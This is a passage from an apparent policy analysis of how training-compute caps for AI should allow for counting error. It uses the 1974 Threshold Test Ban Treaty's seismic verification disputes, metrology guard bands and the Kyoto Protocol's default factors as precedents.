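Aguirre suggests counting every computation that could have affected the model, including data preparation and the training of any larger model that taught it. This covers far more than the EU's rules do. The student model in the earlier example, trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP by a teacher that took 10^26, would count as 1.05 × 10^26, or 21 times the EU figure. A cap of 10^27 is therefore stricter under Aguirre's rules than under the EU's, and for such a model the difference is much larger than any likely measurement error.

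Aguirre chose 10^27 because it was above the compute of any model at the time. Epoch AI has since estimated that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 operations, half the cap. If that estimate is too low by more than a factor of two, which is possible for a closed model, Grok 4 already exceeds the highest proposed limit.

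## The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty: enforcing a limit that could not be measured exactly

Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty as a precedent for numerical caps. President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it on 3 July 1974, limiting underground nuclear weapon tests to a yield of 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Each country could measure its own tests to within about 10% by analysing the radioactive products. For the other country's tests, it relied on seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometres away, and those estimates could be wrong by a factor of two.

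Measurement error had little to do with the choice of limit. According to a participant's memoir, *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), negotiators drafted the treaty in about three weeks and left the limit blank. Van der Vink and Paine write in *The Politics of Verification* (1993) that the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and the Secretary of Defense then insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations could monitor any of these limits, and 150 was probably chosen because it interfered least with American weapons development. The limit did not take effect until April 1976, so both sides had almost two years to test larger warheads first.

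### From seismic waves to kilotons

An underground explosion sends pressure waves, called P waves, through the Earth. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains how seismologists turn these waves into a yield. They first calculate a magnitude:

m = log₁₀(A / T) + C

A is the largest ground movement in the first few seconds, in nanometres, T is the duration of that wave cycle in seconds, and C corrects for distance. They average m over many stations and compare it with explosions of known yield, using

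m = a + b × log₁₀(Y) + site correction

Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants fitted to the known explosions. The US government kept its values of a and b secret, but b is about 0.8 for explosions in hard rock. An error of 0.1 in the magnitude therefore changes the yield by a factor of 1.3, and an error of 0.24 changes it by a factor of two.

Individual stations typically disagree by 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units, because local rock can strengthen or weaken the waves. Correcting for the known effects at each station reduces the disagreement to between 0.10 and 0.15, and averaging over many stations reduces it further. Averaging doesn't remove an error in the correction for the test site, because that error is the same at every station.

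### What a factor of two means

The US government judged its estimates of Soviet yields to be accurate to within a factor of two, with 95% confidence. If the Soviet Union tested at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, 95% of the estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and half would fall between about 118 and 190. Because the errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the same figures give the chance that a test above the limit would look compliant. The table shows this chance for a factor of two and for two smaller uncertainties.

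| True yield (kilotons) | Multiple of the limit | Chance of reading 150 or less, factor of 2 | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 180 | 1.2 | 30% | 19% | 9% |
| 200 | 1.33 | 21% | 8% | 1.6% |
| 225 | 1.5 | 13% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| 300 | 2.0 | 2.5% | 0.04% | Under 0.001% |

A Defense Department witness told Congress in 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" have a yield as high as 300. Testing at 300 kilotons, twice the treaty's limit, would still have been risky for the Soviet Union, because such a test had only a 1 in 40 chance of being estimated at 150 or less, and the same chance of being estimated at 600 or more.

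The Office of Technology Assessment adds that two such tests would both look compliant only once in 1,600 attempts, and three only once in 64,000. These figures are too low because they are correct only if each test's error is independent. According to the same study, most of the factor of two came from uncertainty about the site correction, which affects every test at a site in the same way. If all the error were shared like this, two tests at the same site would have the same 1 in 40 chance as one. The true figure for two such tests is between 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,600.

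A test could also read somewhat above the 150-kiloton limit without drawing an accusation. The study compares the treaty to a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, which police don't enforce at 58.7 because speedometers and radar are imprecise. By that standard, concluding that a violation was likely would take a reading of about 180 to 190 kilotons. With a factor-of-two uncertainty, even a threshold of 190 separates lawful tests from violations poorly, because a quarter of tests at the limit would read above it and a tenth of 300-kiloton tests would read below it. With a factor of 1.3, only 4% of tests at the limit would read above 190, and almost no 300-kiloton test would read below it.

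### Hot rock under Nevada

The United States had fitted its formula to its own tests in Nevada and to French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits P waves well. An explosion there produces a larger magnitude than an equal explosion in Nevada, so the formula overestimates the yield of Soviet tests at that site unless it is corrected for the difference in rock.

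American seismologists had evidence of this effect long before the treaty. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island, where the rock also transmits P waves well. The Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the true yield, an error of 0.57 orders of magnitude.

Seismologists could estimate the correction from surface waves, because these largely bypass the hot rock. For explosions with equally strong surface waves, P-wave magnitudes were 0.3 to 0.4 units higher at the Soviet site than at the Nevada site. With b at 0.8, leaving out a correction of 0.35 would make a 150-kiloton Soviet test look like one of about 410 kilotons.

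### Accusations of cheating

When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claims. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel unanimously accepted that its formula needed a site correction, but recommended only about half the value the data suggested because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet yields. If the right correction was 0.35, applying half of it would still have made a 150-kiloton test look like 250 kilotons.

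The government raised the correction several times over the following decade. Van der Vink and Paine write that it still repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations between 1981 and 1990, and they blame the low correction. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also attributed the accusations to a failure to account properly for differences between the sites. Sykes recalculated the yields in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* and concluded that the Soviet Union had complied and that the limit had restrained its warhead development.

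By 1988, about 10 of the more than 200 Soviet tests since the signing still had best estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. The same method put about as many American tests above the limit. Random measurement error would produce both results if the two countries often tested close to 150 kilotons. With a factor-of-two uncertainty, 20 tests at exactly the limit would have a 92% chance of producing at least one reading of 225 kilotons or more.

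The six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 are better evidence than any single reading. Sykes and other seismologists used P waves and a correction of 0.35 to estimate their yields at 140 to 176 kilotons, with an average of 153. When they included surface waves where they had them, the average fell to 150 and the highest estimate to 161. Statistical studies at Lawrence Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, also found a pattern consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

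The accusers also pointed out that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan had become markedly bigger about two years after the treaty was signed, which might mean that the Soviet Union had first tested at the limit and then above it. But it might equally have started below the limit, or moved its larger tests there from the Arctic. In 1990 the US government softened its charge, saying only that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the limit.

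### Allowing for a test that went wrong

The two countries had agreed on some tolerance from the start. An understanding submitted to the US Senate with the treaty says that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations. Either side could still request consultations about them. The understanding gives no figure for "slight".

This tolerance covered errors in predicting a yield, not errors in measuring it. Designers couldn't know exactly how powerful a new device would be, and in 1954 an American test called Bravo had produced more than twice the expected yield. A country could therefore exceed the limit by accident even if all measurements were perfect. A test of exactly 150 kilotons could also appear to exceed it because of measurement error, which the understanding doesn't mention.

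### Calibration and better measurements

The *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, signed with the treaty, provided data for the site correction. It required each country to disclose the geology of its test sites and the yields of two past tests in each geologically distinct area. Those yields had to be at least a tenth of the limit, and preferably close to the limit. All future weapon tests had to take place in the declared areas, so that the calibration based on the disclosed yields would apply to them.

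The countries did not have to exchange these data until they ratified the treaty, and the Senate refused to ratify it, partly because senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields well enough. The data would have reduced those doubts, but because ratification was delayed, the exchange didn't take place until June 1988. The protocol also provided no independent check on the yields a country declared.

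Scatter was easier to reduce. Seismologists could estimate the yield from several types of wave and combine the results. For Z independent methods, each with an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is

F = e^(ln K / √Z)

Combining three methods that are each uncertain by a factor of two reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.5. For tests in Nevada, the methods were uncertain by factors of 1.45, 1.74 and 2.13, and their weighted average by a factor of 1.33. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the same approach could measure the yields of large Soviet tests to within a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 without calibration, and 1.3 with it.

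The Reagan administration preferred an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and how fast the cable shortened indicated the yield. The administration claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons, no better than calibrated seismology. A one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable could change an estimate near the limit by 50 kilotons.

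In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured a nuclear test at the other's site. At the American test, the on-site CORRTEX method gave about 155 to 163 kilotons, so the United States had apparently exceeded the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, as planned. For the Soviet test, Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, obtained 113 kilotons from seismic waves, very close to the on-site measurements. Their uncertainty factor was 1.28 at 68% confidence, or about 1.6 at 95%, so such close agreement was partly luck.

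A new protocol in 1990 combined the methods. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it provided for seismic monitoring and on-site yield measurement of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. It also gave the other side a right to on-site inspection of tests above 35 kilotons. The Senate approved ratification that September, 16 years after the treaty was signed. The National Academies later said that the countries' cooperation under the treaty had led to a shared understanding of how seismic magnitude relates to yield at their test sites.

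### Was the error militarily significant?

The Nixon and Ford administrations had considered a factor of two good enough. They reasoned that monitoring would expose a sustained series of tests above the limit, and that the Soviet Union would gain little from a single undetected violation. Their standard was looser than the later one because they applied the factor of two at 90% confidence, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 at 95% (the Office of Technology Assessment rounds it up to 2.5).

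Reagan's officials disagreed, arguing that most Soviet intercontinental missiles now carried warheads of around 500 kilotons, so an occasional test at 300 to 450 kilotons could be valuable. They were right that the importance of an error depends on which weapons lie just above the limit. But both countries had tested larger warheads before the limit took effect, and missiles had since become more accurate, which made high yields less important. A country testing at those yields would also have run a substantial risk of exposure, because even if every estimate came out a third too low, a 450-kiloton test would have been estimated at 300 kilotons, twice the limit.

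Van der Vink and Paine argue that the dispute arose mostly because officials who opposed a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay further negotiations. They quote a former Pentagon official who described such a strategy. Their account is not neutral, since Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study and Paine worked for an environmental group that ran seismic stations near the Soviet test site. Still, the acceptable error fell from a factor of two to 1.3 without a clear military reason, when the administration proposed a method with a claimed error of a factor of 1.3.

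The drafters of a compute cap could avoid this by deciding how much error they will accept before they choose a counting method. They would need to consider how much more dangerous a model could be if it used 1.3, two or three times the permitted compute, which they can't determine from a measurement method's accuracy.

### What carries over to a compute cap

The kiloton has a fairly simple definition. Scientists first defined it as the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, but found this imprecise and settled on 10^12 calories. Some ambiguity remains about how quickly energy must be released to count, and about energy from neutrons interacting with the surrounding ground, but the differences are slight. Training compute has no such common definition, and calibration can't supply one.

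A training run is easier to control than an explosion, which releases its energy in less than a millionth of a second. Each step of a training run adds a known number of operations, and the run lasts days or months. Inspectors can track the total and stop a declared run before it reaches the cap. A compute treaty therefore needs little allowance for slight, unintended breaches, at least when a developer trains under inspection.

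Secret training runs are harder to find than nuclear tests. Seismic stations around the world detect a 150-kiloton explosion, so the treaty dispute was only about how large the tests were. A training run produces no comparable signal, and even an accurate counting method can't be applied to a run that nobody has discovered.

Calibration does carry over to training compute, since inspectors could measure a short run whose operations they had counted exactly and use the result to estimate longer runs from chip time. As with the geological areas, each calibration would apply only under similar conditions, including the same type of chip, number format and training software. A short benchmark would also miss restarts and downtime, as the gap between NVIDIA's and Meta's utilisation figures for Llama showed. The parties should exchange these measurements before a cap takes effect, so that ratification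 doesn't depend on data they will receive only later.

The 1977 panel built caution into the correction itself, which made lawful tests look like violations and hid how much caution it had added. Compute inspectors would make the same mistake if they assumed the highest plausible utilisation and then reported the result as their best estimate. It would be better to publish the best estimate and state the margin separately.

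The biggest difference is that a weapons programme usually needs many tests, while a single training run can produce a dangerous model, so a developer has to escape detection only once. The developer also knows its own utilisation and number format, so it may know in advance which way an inspector's estimate will be wrong. A Soviet planner couldn't choose the random error in a seismic reading, but a developer can secretly train in four bits, knowing that inspectors who assume 16-bit arithmetic will undercount its compute every time.

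## Adding accounting error to the margin: a worked calculation

Suppose the parties to a treaty have agreed on the highest true training compute they will allow, S. Inspectors never see the true figure, only a count, and the count may fall short of the truth by a factor of e. A run counted at C operations may then have used as many as e × C. To keep every run at or below S, inspectors have to reject any count above

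counted cap = S / e

If S is 10^24 FLOP, the cap on counted compute is 5 × 10^23 FLOP when a count can be as low as half the true amount, and 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP when it can be as low as a third. Overcounts don't appear in the formula because they can only stop lawful runs.

The formula treats e as a limit that no error exceeds. Most real errors have no such limit. Many counts are close and a few are far off, so the right e depends on how often the parties can tolerate a mistake. It also depends on the rest of the safety margin, because a twofold error in the count doesn't always require doubling the margin.

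### Guard bands

Laboratories face the same problem when they test whether a product meets a legal limit. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), calls the gap between the limit and the highest accepted measurement a guard band. For a compute cap, the limit is S, the highest accepted count is S/e, and the guard band is a factor of e.

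With a given measuring method, a guard band can reduce either of two risks only by increasing the other. OIML calls these consumer's risk, the chance of accepting an item that breaks the limit, and producer's risk, the chance of rejecting one that meets it. Under a compute cap, they are the risks of allowing a training run that exceeds the cap and of blocking one that complies.

OIML gives the example of a factory machine that makes 10% of its resistors outside the permitted range. Inspectors accept a resistor only if its measured value is at least a small margin inside the range. They accept 84 of every 100 resistors, and only one of those is bad, but 7 of the 16 they reject are within the range.

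The width of the guard band depends on how much the counts scatter. Suppose "a factor of two" means a 95% range with normally distributed errors on a logarithmic scale, as it did for Soviet nuclear tests. JCGM (2008), the standard guide to measurement uncertainty, divides the half-width of such a range by 1.96 to get the standard deviation. This gives 0.30 / 1.96 = 0.154 orders of magnitude for a factor of two and 0.243 for a factor of three.

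Dividing the cap by the full factor of two would leave a 2.5% chance that a run of exactly S passes, because only half of the 5% of errors larger than that are undercounts. If the parties accept a 5% chance, OIML's multiplier is 1.64 standard deviations, and the guard band is 1.64 × 0.154 = 0.25 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.8. For an error of a factor of three, the guard band is a factor of 2.5.

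| Chance that a run of exactly S passes | Standard deviations | Guard band if counts scatter by a factor of 2 | Guard band for a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 3.0 | 5.7 |

A 5% chance is tolerable even in a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe, because it applies to a run of exactly S, which is still permissible. The chance falls quickly for runs above S, as the next table shows for counts that scatter by a factor of two.

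| True compute relative to S | Chance of passing without a guard band | With a guard band of 1.8 | With a guard band of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Over 99.9% | 96% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 63% | 13% |
| 0.7 | 84% | 26% | 2% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 13% | 0.3% | Under 0.01% |
| 2.0 | 2.5% | 0.02% | Under 0.01% |

The narrower band stops nearly all runs at 1.5 times the limit, but it also blocks about three in four lawful runs at 0.7 times the limit. The wider band stops hardly any more of the dangerous runs and blocks most runs at half the limit.

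Better counting reduces both risks. If counts scatter by only a factor of 1.3, a guard band of 1.25 gives the same 5% risk at the limit, and the run at 0.7 times S passes 85% of the time.

OIML points out that wrong decisions are rare when few items lie near the limit. But many training runs will lie near a compute cap, because developers who want the strongest legal model will all aim just below it.

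Punishing a developer calls for a higher threshold than approving a run. In an OIML example, police use a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has exceeded a limit of 100 km/h, they should issue a ticket only if the radar reads about 107 km/h or more. For compute counts that scatter by a factor of two, the same certainty requires a count of three times S. With S at 10^24, inspectors could approve runs counted at up to 5.6 × 10^23 and treat only counts above 3 × 10^24 as proof of a violation. They would hold runs with counts between these thresholds and count again. This approach would suit the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, under which a mistaken accusation could lead to sanctions or an attack on a data centre.

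### Adding the error to a tenfold margin

S is already below the compute the parties think dangerous. Heim and Koessler suggest a buffer of about tenfold just for future improvements in what developers do to a model after pre-training. This calculation assumes a danger level of 10^25 FLOP and a tenfold margin for everything except counting error, which puts S at 10^24 FLOP.

Adding the counting error in full means multiplying the factors, for a total margin of 20 or 30. The alternative is the root-sum-of-squares method, which JCGM prescribes for independent errors. It squares each error, adds the squares and takes the root. For a product such as the hardware formula, the calculation is exact if it uses logarithms:

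√(1² + 0.30²) = 1.04 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 11

√(1² + 0.48²) = 1.11 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 13

| Treatment of the error | Total margin, factor of 2 | Counted cap (FLOP) | Total margin, factor of 3 | Counted cap (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 10 | 10 × 10^23 | 10 | 10 × 10^23 |
| Root-sum-of-squares | 11 | 9.0 × 10^23 | 13 | 7.8 × 10^23 |
| 95% guard band, added in full | 18 | 5.6 × 10^23 | 25 | 4.0 × 10^23 |
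| Whole factor, added in full | 20 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 30 | 3.3 × 10^23 |

Adding the squares of the two uncertainties increases the margin only slightly because a large undercount rarely coincides with an unusually low danger level.

Suppose the tenfold margin leaves a 5% chance that danger begins below S. If inspectors approve a run counted at exactly S, and counts scatter by a factor of two, the chance that the run is dangerous rises from 5% to 5.6%. With a factor of three, it rises to 6.4%. A constant undercount raises the chance more, because it reduces the margin in every run. If every count is too low by a factor of two, the chance is 13%, and with a factor of three, it is 20%.

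The two methods also protect different things. A guard band added in full ensures that hardly any run exceeds S, whatever the danger level turns out to be. The squares only limit the overall chance of a dangerous run. A run of exactly S would still pass about 39% of the time if counts scatter by a factor of two, and 33% of the time for a factor of three. Parties who see S as a promise to one another will want the guard band. Parties who chose S only as a cautious figure can use the squares. (Strictly, both errors should be at the same confidence level. If the tenfold margin is a one-sided 95% figure, the squares give 10.7 and 11.9.)

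### When the squares are too generous

Known biases have to be corrected before the errors are combined. NIST, the US standards institute, assumes in its guidelines that measurements have been corrected for every recognised systematic effect, so only the uncertainty of each correction goes into the sum of squares. If a profiler counts a multiplication and an addition as one operation, its count of these operations has to be multiplied by exactly two, and this correction adds no uncertainty. If inspectors know that counts are too low but can't correct them, they have to add the largest plausible bias to the margin in full.

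The same applies when a developer can choose between several defensible counts. With one count subject to random error, a run of exactly S has a 5% chance of passing a guard band of 1.8. If the developer can make two independent counts and submit the lower one, the chance rises to 10%. With five counts, it is 23%. A developer who knows in advance that one method will give half the true figure can plan a run at twice the limit, and averaging will not correct that error. A fixed counting rule removes the choice of method, so the error can again be treated as random scatter.

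Often a developer can choose only part of the error. Suppose the rules let the developer vary the count by a factor of 1.4, and random error accounts for another factor of 1.4. The first factor multiplies the margin and the second is combined with it in quadrature, for a total of about 14, compared with 20 if both multiplied the margin.

Using the squares also assumes that the whole tenfold margin allows for uncertainty. Some of it may cover changes the drafters expect, such as better algorithms, and an expected change doesn't cancel against a counting error. If a factor of four covers expected progress and a factor of 2.5 covers uncertainty, only the 2.5 goes under the square root, and the total margin is 13 for a factor-of-two error and 17 for a factor of three. If the full factor of ten covers expected progress, the guard band has to be added in full.

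Independence is also doubtful. A developer with exceptional engineers may reach a higher utilisation than inspectors assume, which makes the count too low, and the same engineers may get more capability out of each operation, which lowers the danger level. JCGM's formula for correlated errors adds a term for this:

total² = a² + b² + 2 × r × a × b

Here a and b are the two errors in orders of magnitude, and r is the correlation between them. The errors add in quadrature when r = 0 and add directly when r = 1. Raising r from 0 to 0.5 increases the total margin from 11 to 15 for an accounting error of a factor of two, and from 13 to 20 for a factor of three. Nobody has measured this correlation, so the choice of r would be a judgement.

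### The error enters twice

A counting error affects a cap when drafters estimate the compute of an existing model to place the danger level, and again when inspectors count a new run. An overcount does the harm in the first case and an undercount in the second, so the margin that remains is

true margin = intended margin × (run's count / run's true compute) / (reference count / reference's true compute)

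If the reference count is twice its true value and the run's count is half its true value, a tenfold margin shrinks to 10 × 0.5 / 2 = 2.5. If both errors are instead a factor of three, the margin shrinks to about 1.1, which is almost no margin.

Such bad luck is unlikely if the two errors are random and independent. Two errors of a factor of two then combine to a factor of 2.7, and two errors of a factor of three combine to a factor of 4.7. Combining these with the tenfold margin in quadrature on a log scale gives totals of 12 and 16, slightly more than with the policing error alone.

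The larger error mostly determines the combined error. If drafters know the reference model's compute only to within a factor of 3, while inspectors can count new runs to within a factor of 1.3, the combined error is a factor of 3.1. Counting new runs perfectly would only reduce it to 3.0. The parties would gain much more by obtaining the developer's records for the reference model.

The drafters should also avoid allowing for the reference error twice, a mistake JCGM warns against. If they derived their tenfold margin from the spread in the estimated compute of models with similar capabilities, that spread already includes the errors in those estimates. They then need to add an allowance only for the error in counting new runs.

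### When a shared bias cancels

Suppose everyone uses the profiler that reports half the true operations. The reference model took 10^25 FLOP, but the drafters record 5 × 10^24 and set the cap at a tenth of that, 5 × 10^23. A run that the same profiler measures at the cap has used 10^24 FLOP. The bias cancels, so the margin is still tenfold even if nobody discovers the error.

A shared error cancels in a comparison like this one but not in a sum. JCGM gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors, all calibrated against the same standard, which is uncertain by 0.1 ohm. Their total resistance in series is uncertain by 1 ohm, whereas treating the errors as independent would give 0.32 ohm. Likewise, if inspectors count ten equal phases of a training run with one utilisation figure that is 10% too low, the total is also 10% too low, while ten independent errors of 10% would leave an error of only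 about 3% in the total.

The bias cancels only if it is the same for the reference model and the new run, and changing the counting rule between them makes it different. If inspectors replace the faulty profiler with a correct one but leave the cap at 5 × 10^23, the true margin doubles to 20 and the treaty becomes stricter by accident. A new rule that leaves out operations the old one counted would make the treaty looser. The parties should therefore recount the reference models whenever they change the rule, and adjust the cap to match.

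A fixed counting rule can become less accurate as training runs change. Suppose inspectors treat every run as using 16-bit arithmetic. That is correct for a reference model trained in 16 bits, but may give a quarter of the true count for a run in four bits, which would reduce a tenfold margin to 2.5. Training on longer texts has a similar effect if the rule leaves out attention. If attention added 8% to the reference model's operations but doubles those of the new run, the tenfold margin becomes 5.4.

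A simple, slightly wrong rule can therefore be good enough as long as developers train in the same way. Training methods change quickly, so the parties can't rely on this for the life of a treaty. A count that includes attention and identifies number formats will stay comparable for longer.

### Who bears the error

A treaty can lower the cap for every developer by enough to cover the least accurate count it accepts. This is easy to administer, but a developer with excellent records loses as much compute as one with poor records, so developers have no reason to improve their records.

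Inspectors could instead set the guard band according to the accuracy of each developer's count. With S at 10^24 and a 5% risk at the limit, a developer whose count is accurate to within a factor of 1.3 could train up to a count of 8.0 × 10^23. The highest accepted count would be 5.6 × 10^23 for a factor of two and 4.0 × 10^23 for a factor of three. Improving the evidence from a factor of three to a factor of 1.3 could therefore double the compute a developer may use. But developers would understate their uncertainty, so inspectors would have to check that figure as well as the count.

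OIML describes another arrangement, in which both sides accept any measurement within the legal limit but agree on a maximum uncertainty. In one version, the uncertainty of a test may be at most a third of the instrument's permitted error. The EU's 30% rule for compute estimates is similar. Such a rule is simple, but about half of the runs slightly above the limit will pass, so it suits a cap only if the permitted uncertainty is small.

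With conservative default values, missing evidence counts against the developer. If a developer doesn't document its number format, inspectors assume the chip's fastest one, and if it doesn't document its utilisation, they assume the highest plausible figure. Inspectors only have to judge whether the records exist and meet the standard, not how accurate they are.

### The Kyoto Protocol's default factors

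The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, used defaults of this kind. It limited each industrialised country's greenhouse gas emissions to a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. Countries estimated their own emissions, some of which are hard to measure. UNFCCC (2005), a decision by the parties to the UN climate convention, sets out what expert reviewers should do with a deficient estimate.

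Reviewers could adjust an estimate only if it was incomplete or broke the agreed methods, and only after the country had a chance to correct it. They then made their own estimate, usually with a standard method, and multiplied it by a conservativeness factor. The factor raised the estimate for a year in which the limit applied and lowered it for the base year, since a lower base-year estimate made the country's limit tighter.

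| Uncertainty of the estimate | Factor for a year under the limit | Factor for the base year | Combined effect if both are deficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 10% to 30% | 1.06 | 0.94 | 1.13 |
| 30% to 50% | 1.12 | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| 50% to 100% | 1.21 | 0.82 | 1.48 |
| Over 100% | 1.37 | 0.73 | 1.88 |

The factors come from the 75th and 25th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, which is also the distribution assumed here for the scatter in compute counts. The last row uses an uncertainty of 150%, and the figures fit if this means a 95% range of a factor of 2.5 either way. By the same calculation, the conservativeness factor would be 1.27 for a compute count uncertain by a factor of two and 1.46 for one uncertain by a factor of three.

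These are much smaller than the guard bands of 1.8 and 2.5, because the 75th percentile leaves a one in four chance that the adjusted figure is still too low. That risk is tolerable for emissions because a country's total combines many sources over several years, and no single source does much harm. But a single undercounted training run could be dangerous, so a compute treaty should use the same procedure with a higher percentile.

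Several details of the procedure would carry over well. An adjustment could never leave a country better off than its own estimate, so no country could gain by withholding data. A country could later replace an adjusted figure for a year covered by the limit with a properly documented estimate. Reviewers had to publish the original estimate, the adjusted one and the reason for the difference. The American panel that hid its caution inside a correction for Soviet nuclear tests did none of this.

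The review timetable would be too slow for a compute cap. Reviewers had 25 weeks after the submission deadline to list the problems, the country had six weeks to respond, and drafting and comments could take another 12 weeks. Reflection AI's Beam run took 22 days, so inspectors would have to apply the defaults before a run starts and relax them as evidence arrives.

Kyoto's treatment of the base year also fits a compute treaty less well. Under Kyoto, a country with poor base-year data tightened its own limit. If a developer withholds the records of a reference model and the drafters respond with a cautious low estimate, the cap falls for every developer, including those that cooperated. The parties would need another way to obtain those records, such as requiring the developer to disclose them before its next run is approved.

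### Does fast growth make exact counting unnecessary?

Heim and Koessler recommend a standard counting method but argue that "the exact details of these methods are not critical", because pre-training compute was growing about fourfold a year when they wrote in 2024. At that pace, a factor of two is six months of growth and a factor of three is nine and a half. At the fivefold growth in Epoch AI's more recent figure, these are about five and eight months.

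The argument is persuasive for a reporting trigger. A developer that undercounts by half and fails to report one model will probably report the next, which may use several times as much compute. Counts are ambiguous only while a developer's runs are between half and twice the threshold, and if its largest runs grow fourfold a year, they cross that range in one year. A missed report also does limited harm, because the regulator can ask for it later.

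A fixed cap stops the growth that the argument depends on. Developers who obey it can't move past the ambiguous range, so their largest runs stay in that range for as long as the treaty lasts, and no larger run follows to reveal an earlier undercount. Faster chips and new number formats make the problem harder, because they keep changing the errors in the count while the cap stays the same.

Heim and Koessler are partly right that the details of counting are unimportant. Under a cap with a tenfold margin, scatter by a factor of two raised the risk at the limit only from 5% to 5.6%. If safety were the only concern, removing such scatter would not be worth much of inspectors' time. Exactness matters more for biases and for counting choices that a developer can exploit, and both depend on those details. It also matters for enforcement, because two governments can't settle an accusation if one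 has a defensible count above the limit and the other has a defensible count below it.

Heim and Koessler did not mean their argument to cover prohibitions, because they want compute thresholds only as an initial filter. They also argue that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. By that principle, a ban based on compute alone should start at a high threshold, which conflicts with the wide margins that supporters of a cap want. The supporters' best reply is that a regulator can know a model's compute before training but can test its capabilities only once there is a model to test, a point Heim and Koessler also stress.

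### The price of a margin that is too wide

Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in rented chips. At that rate, a run of 10^24 costs about $700,000, and one at the strictest counted cap in the earlier table, 3.3 × 10^23, costs about $230,000. They also cite research finding that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles roughly every two years. A wide margin therefore extends the ban from a few rich companies to start-ups and university groups, and gives inspectors many more runs to check. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that a low threshold creates a "margin of safety", but consider it the option most likely to burden developers of harmless models.

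The method of combining errors can determine whether a real model is legal. Nvidia's four-bit test run, at 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, would be legal if the drafters combined the errors by squares but illegal if they added even a factor-of-two error in full, though their view of the danger would be the same in both cases.

Margins also grow when each person involved adds one. If the analyst who estimates the reference model, the official who writes the cap and the inspector who counts the run each allow a safety factor of two, the total margin is a factor of eight. Three independent errors of that size combine to a factor of only 3.3. No one has to justify the excess factor of 2.4, because it doesn't appear in anyone's calculation.

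Some excess is reasonable, because wrongly allowing a run is harder to repair than wrongly blocking one. A developer whose run was wrongly blocked can return with better records after losing a few months, but inspectors can't undo the training of a dangerous model, and its developer may already have copied it. But that caution belongs in S, where the parties can argue about it openly. If they put it into the counting error instead, better measurement will seem to justify a higher cap even though the danger hasn't changed.
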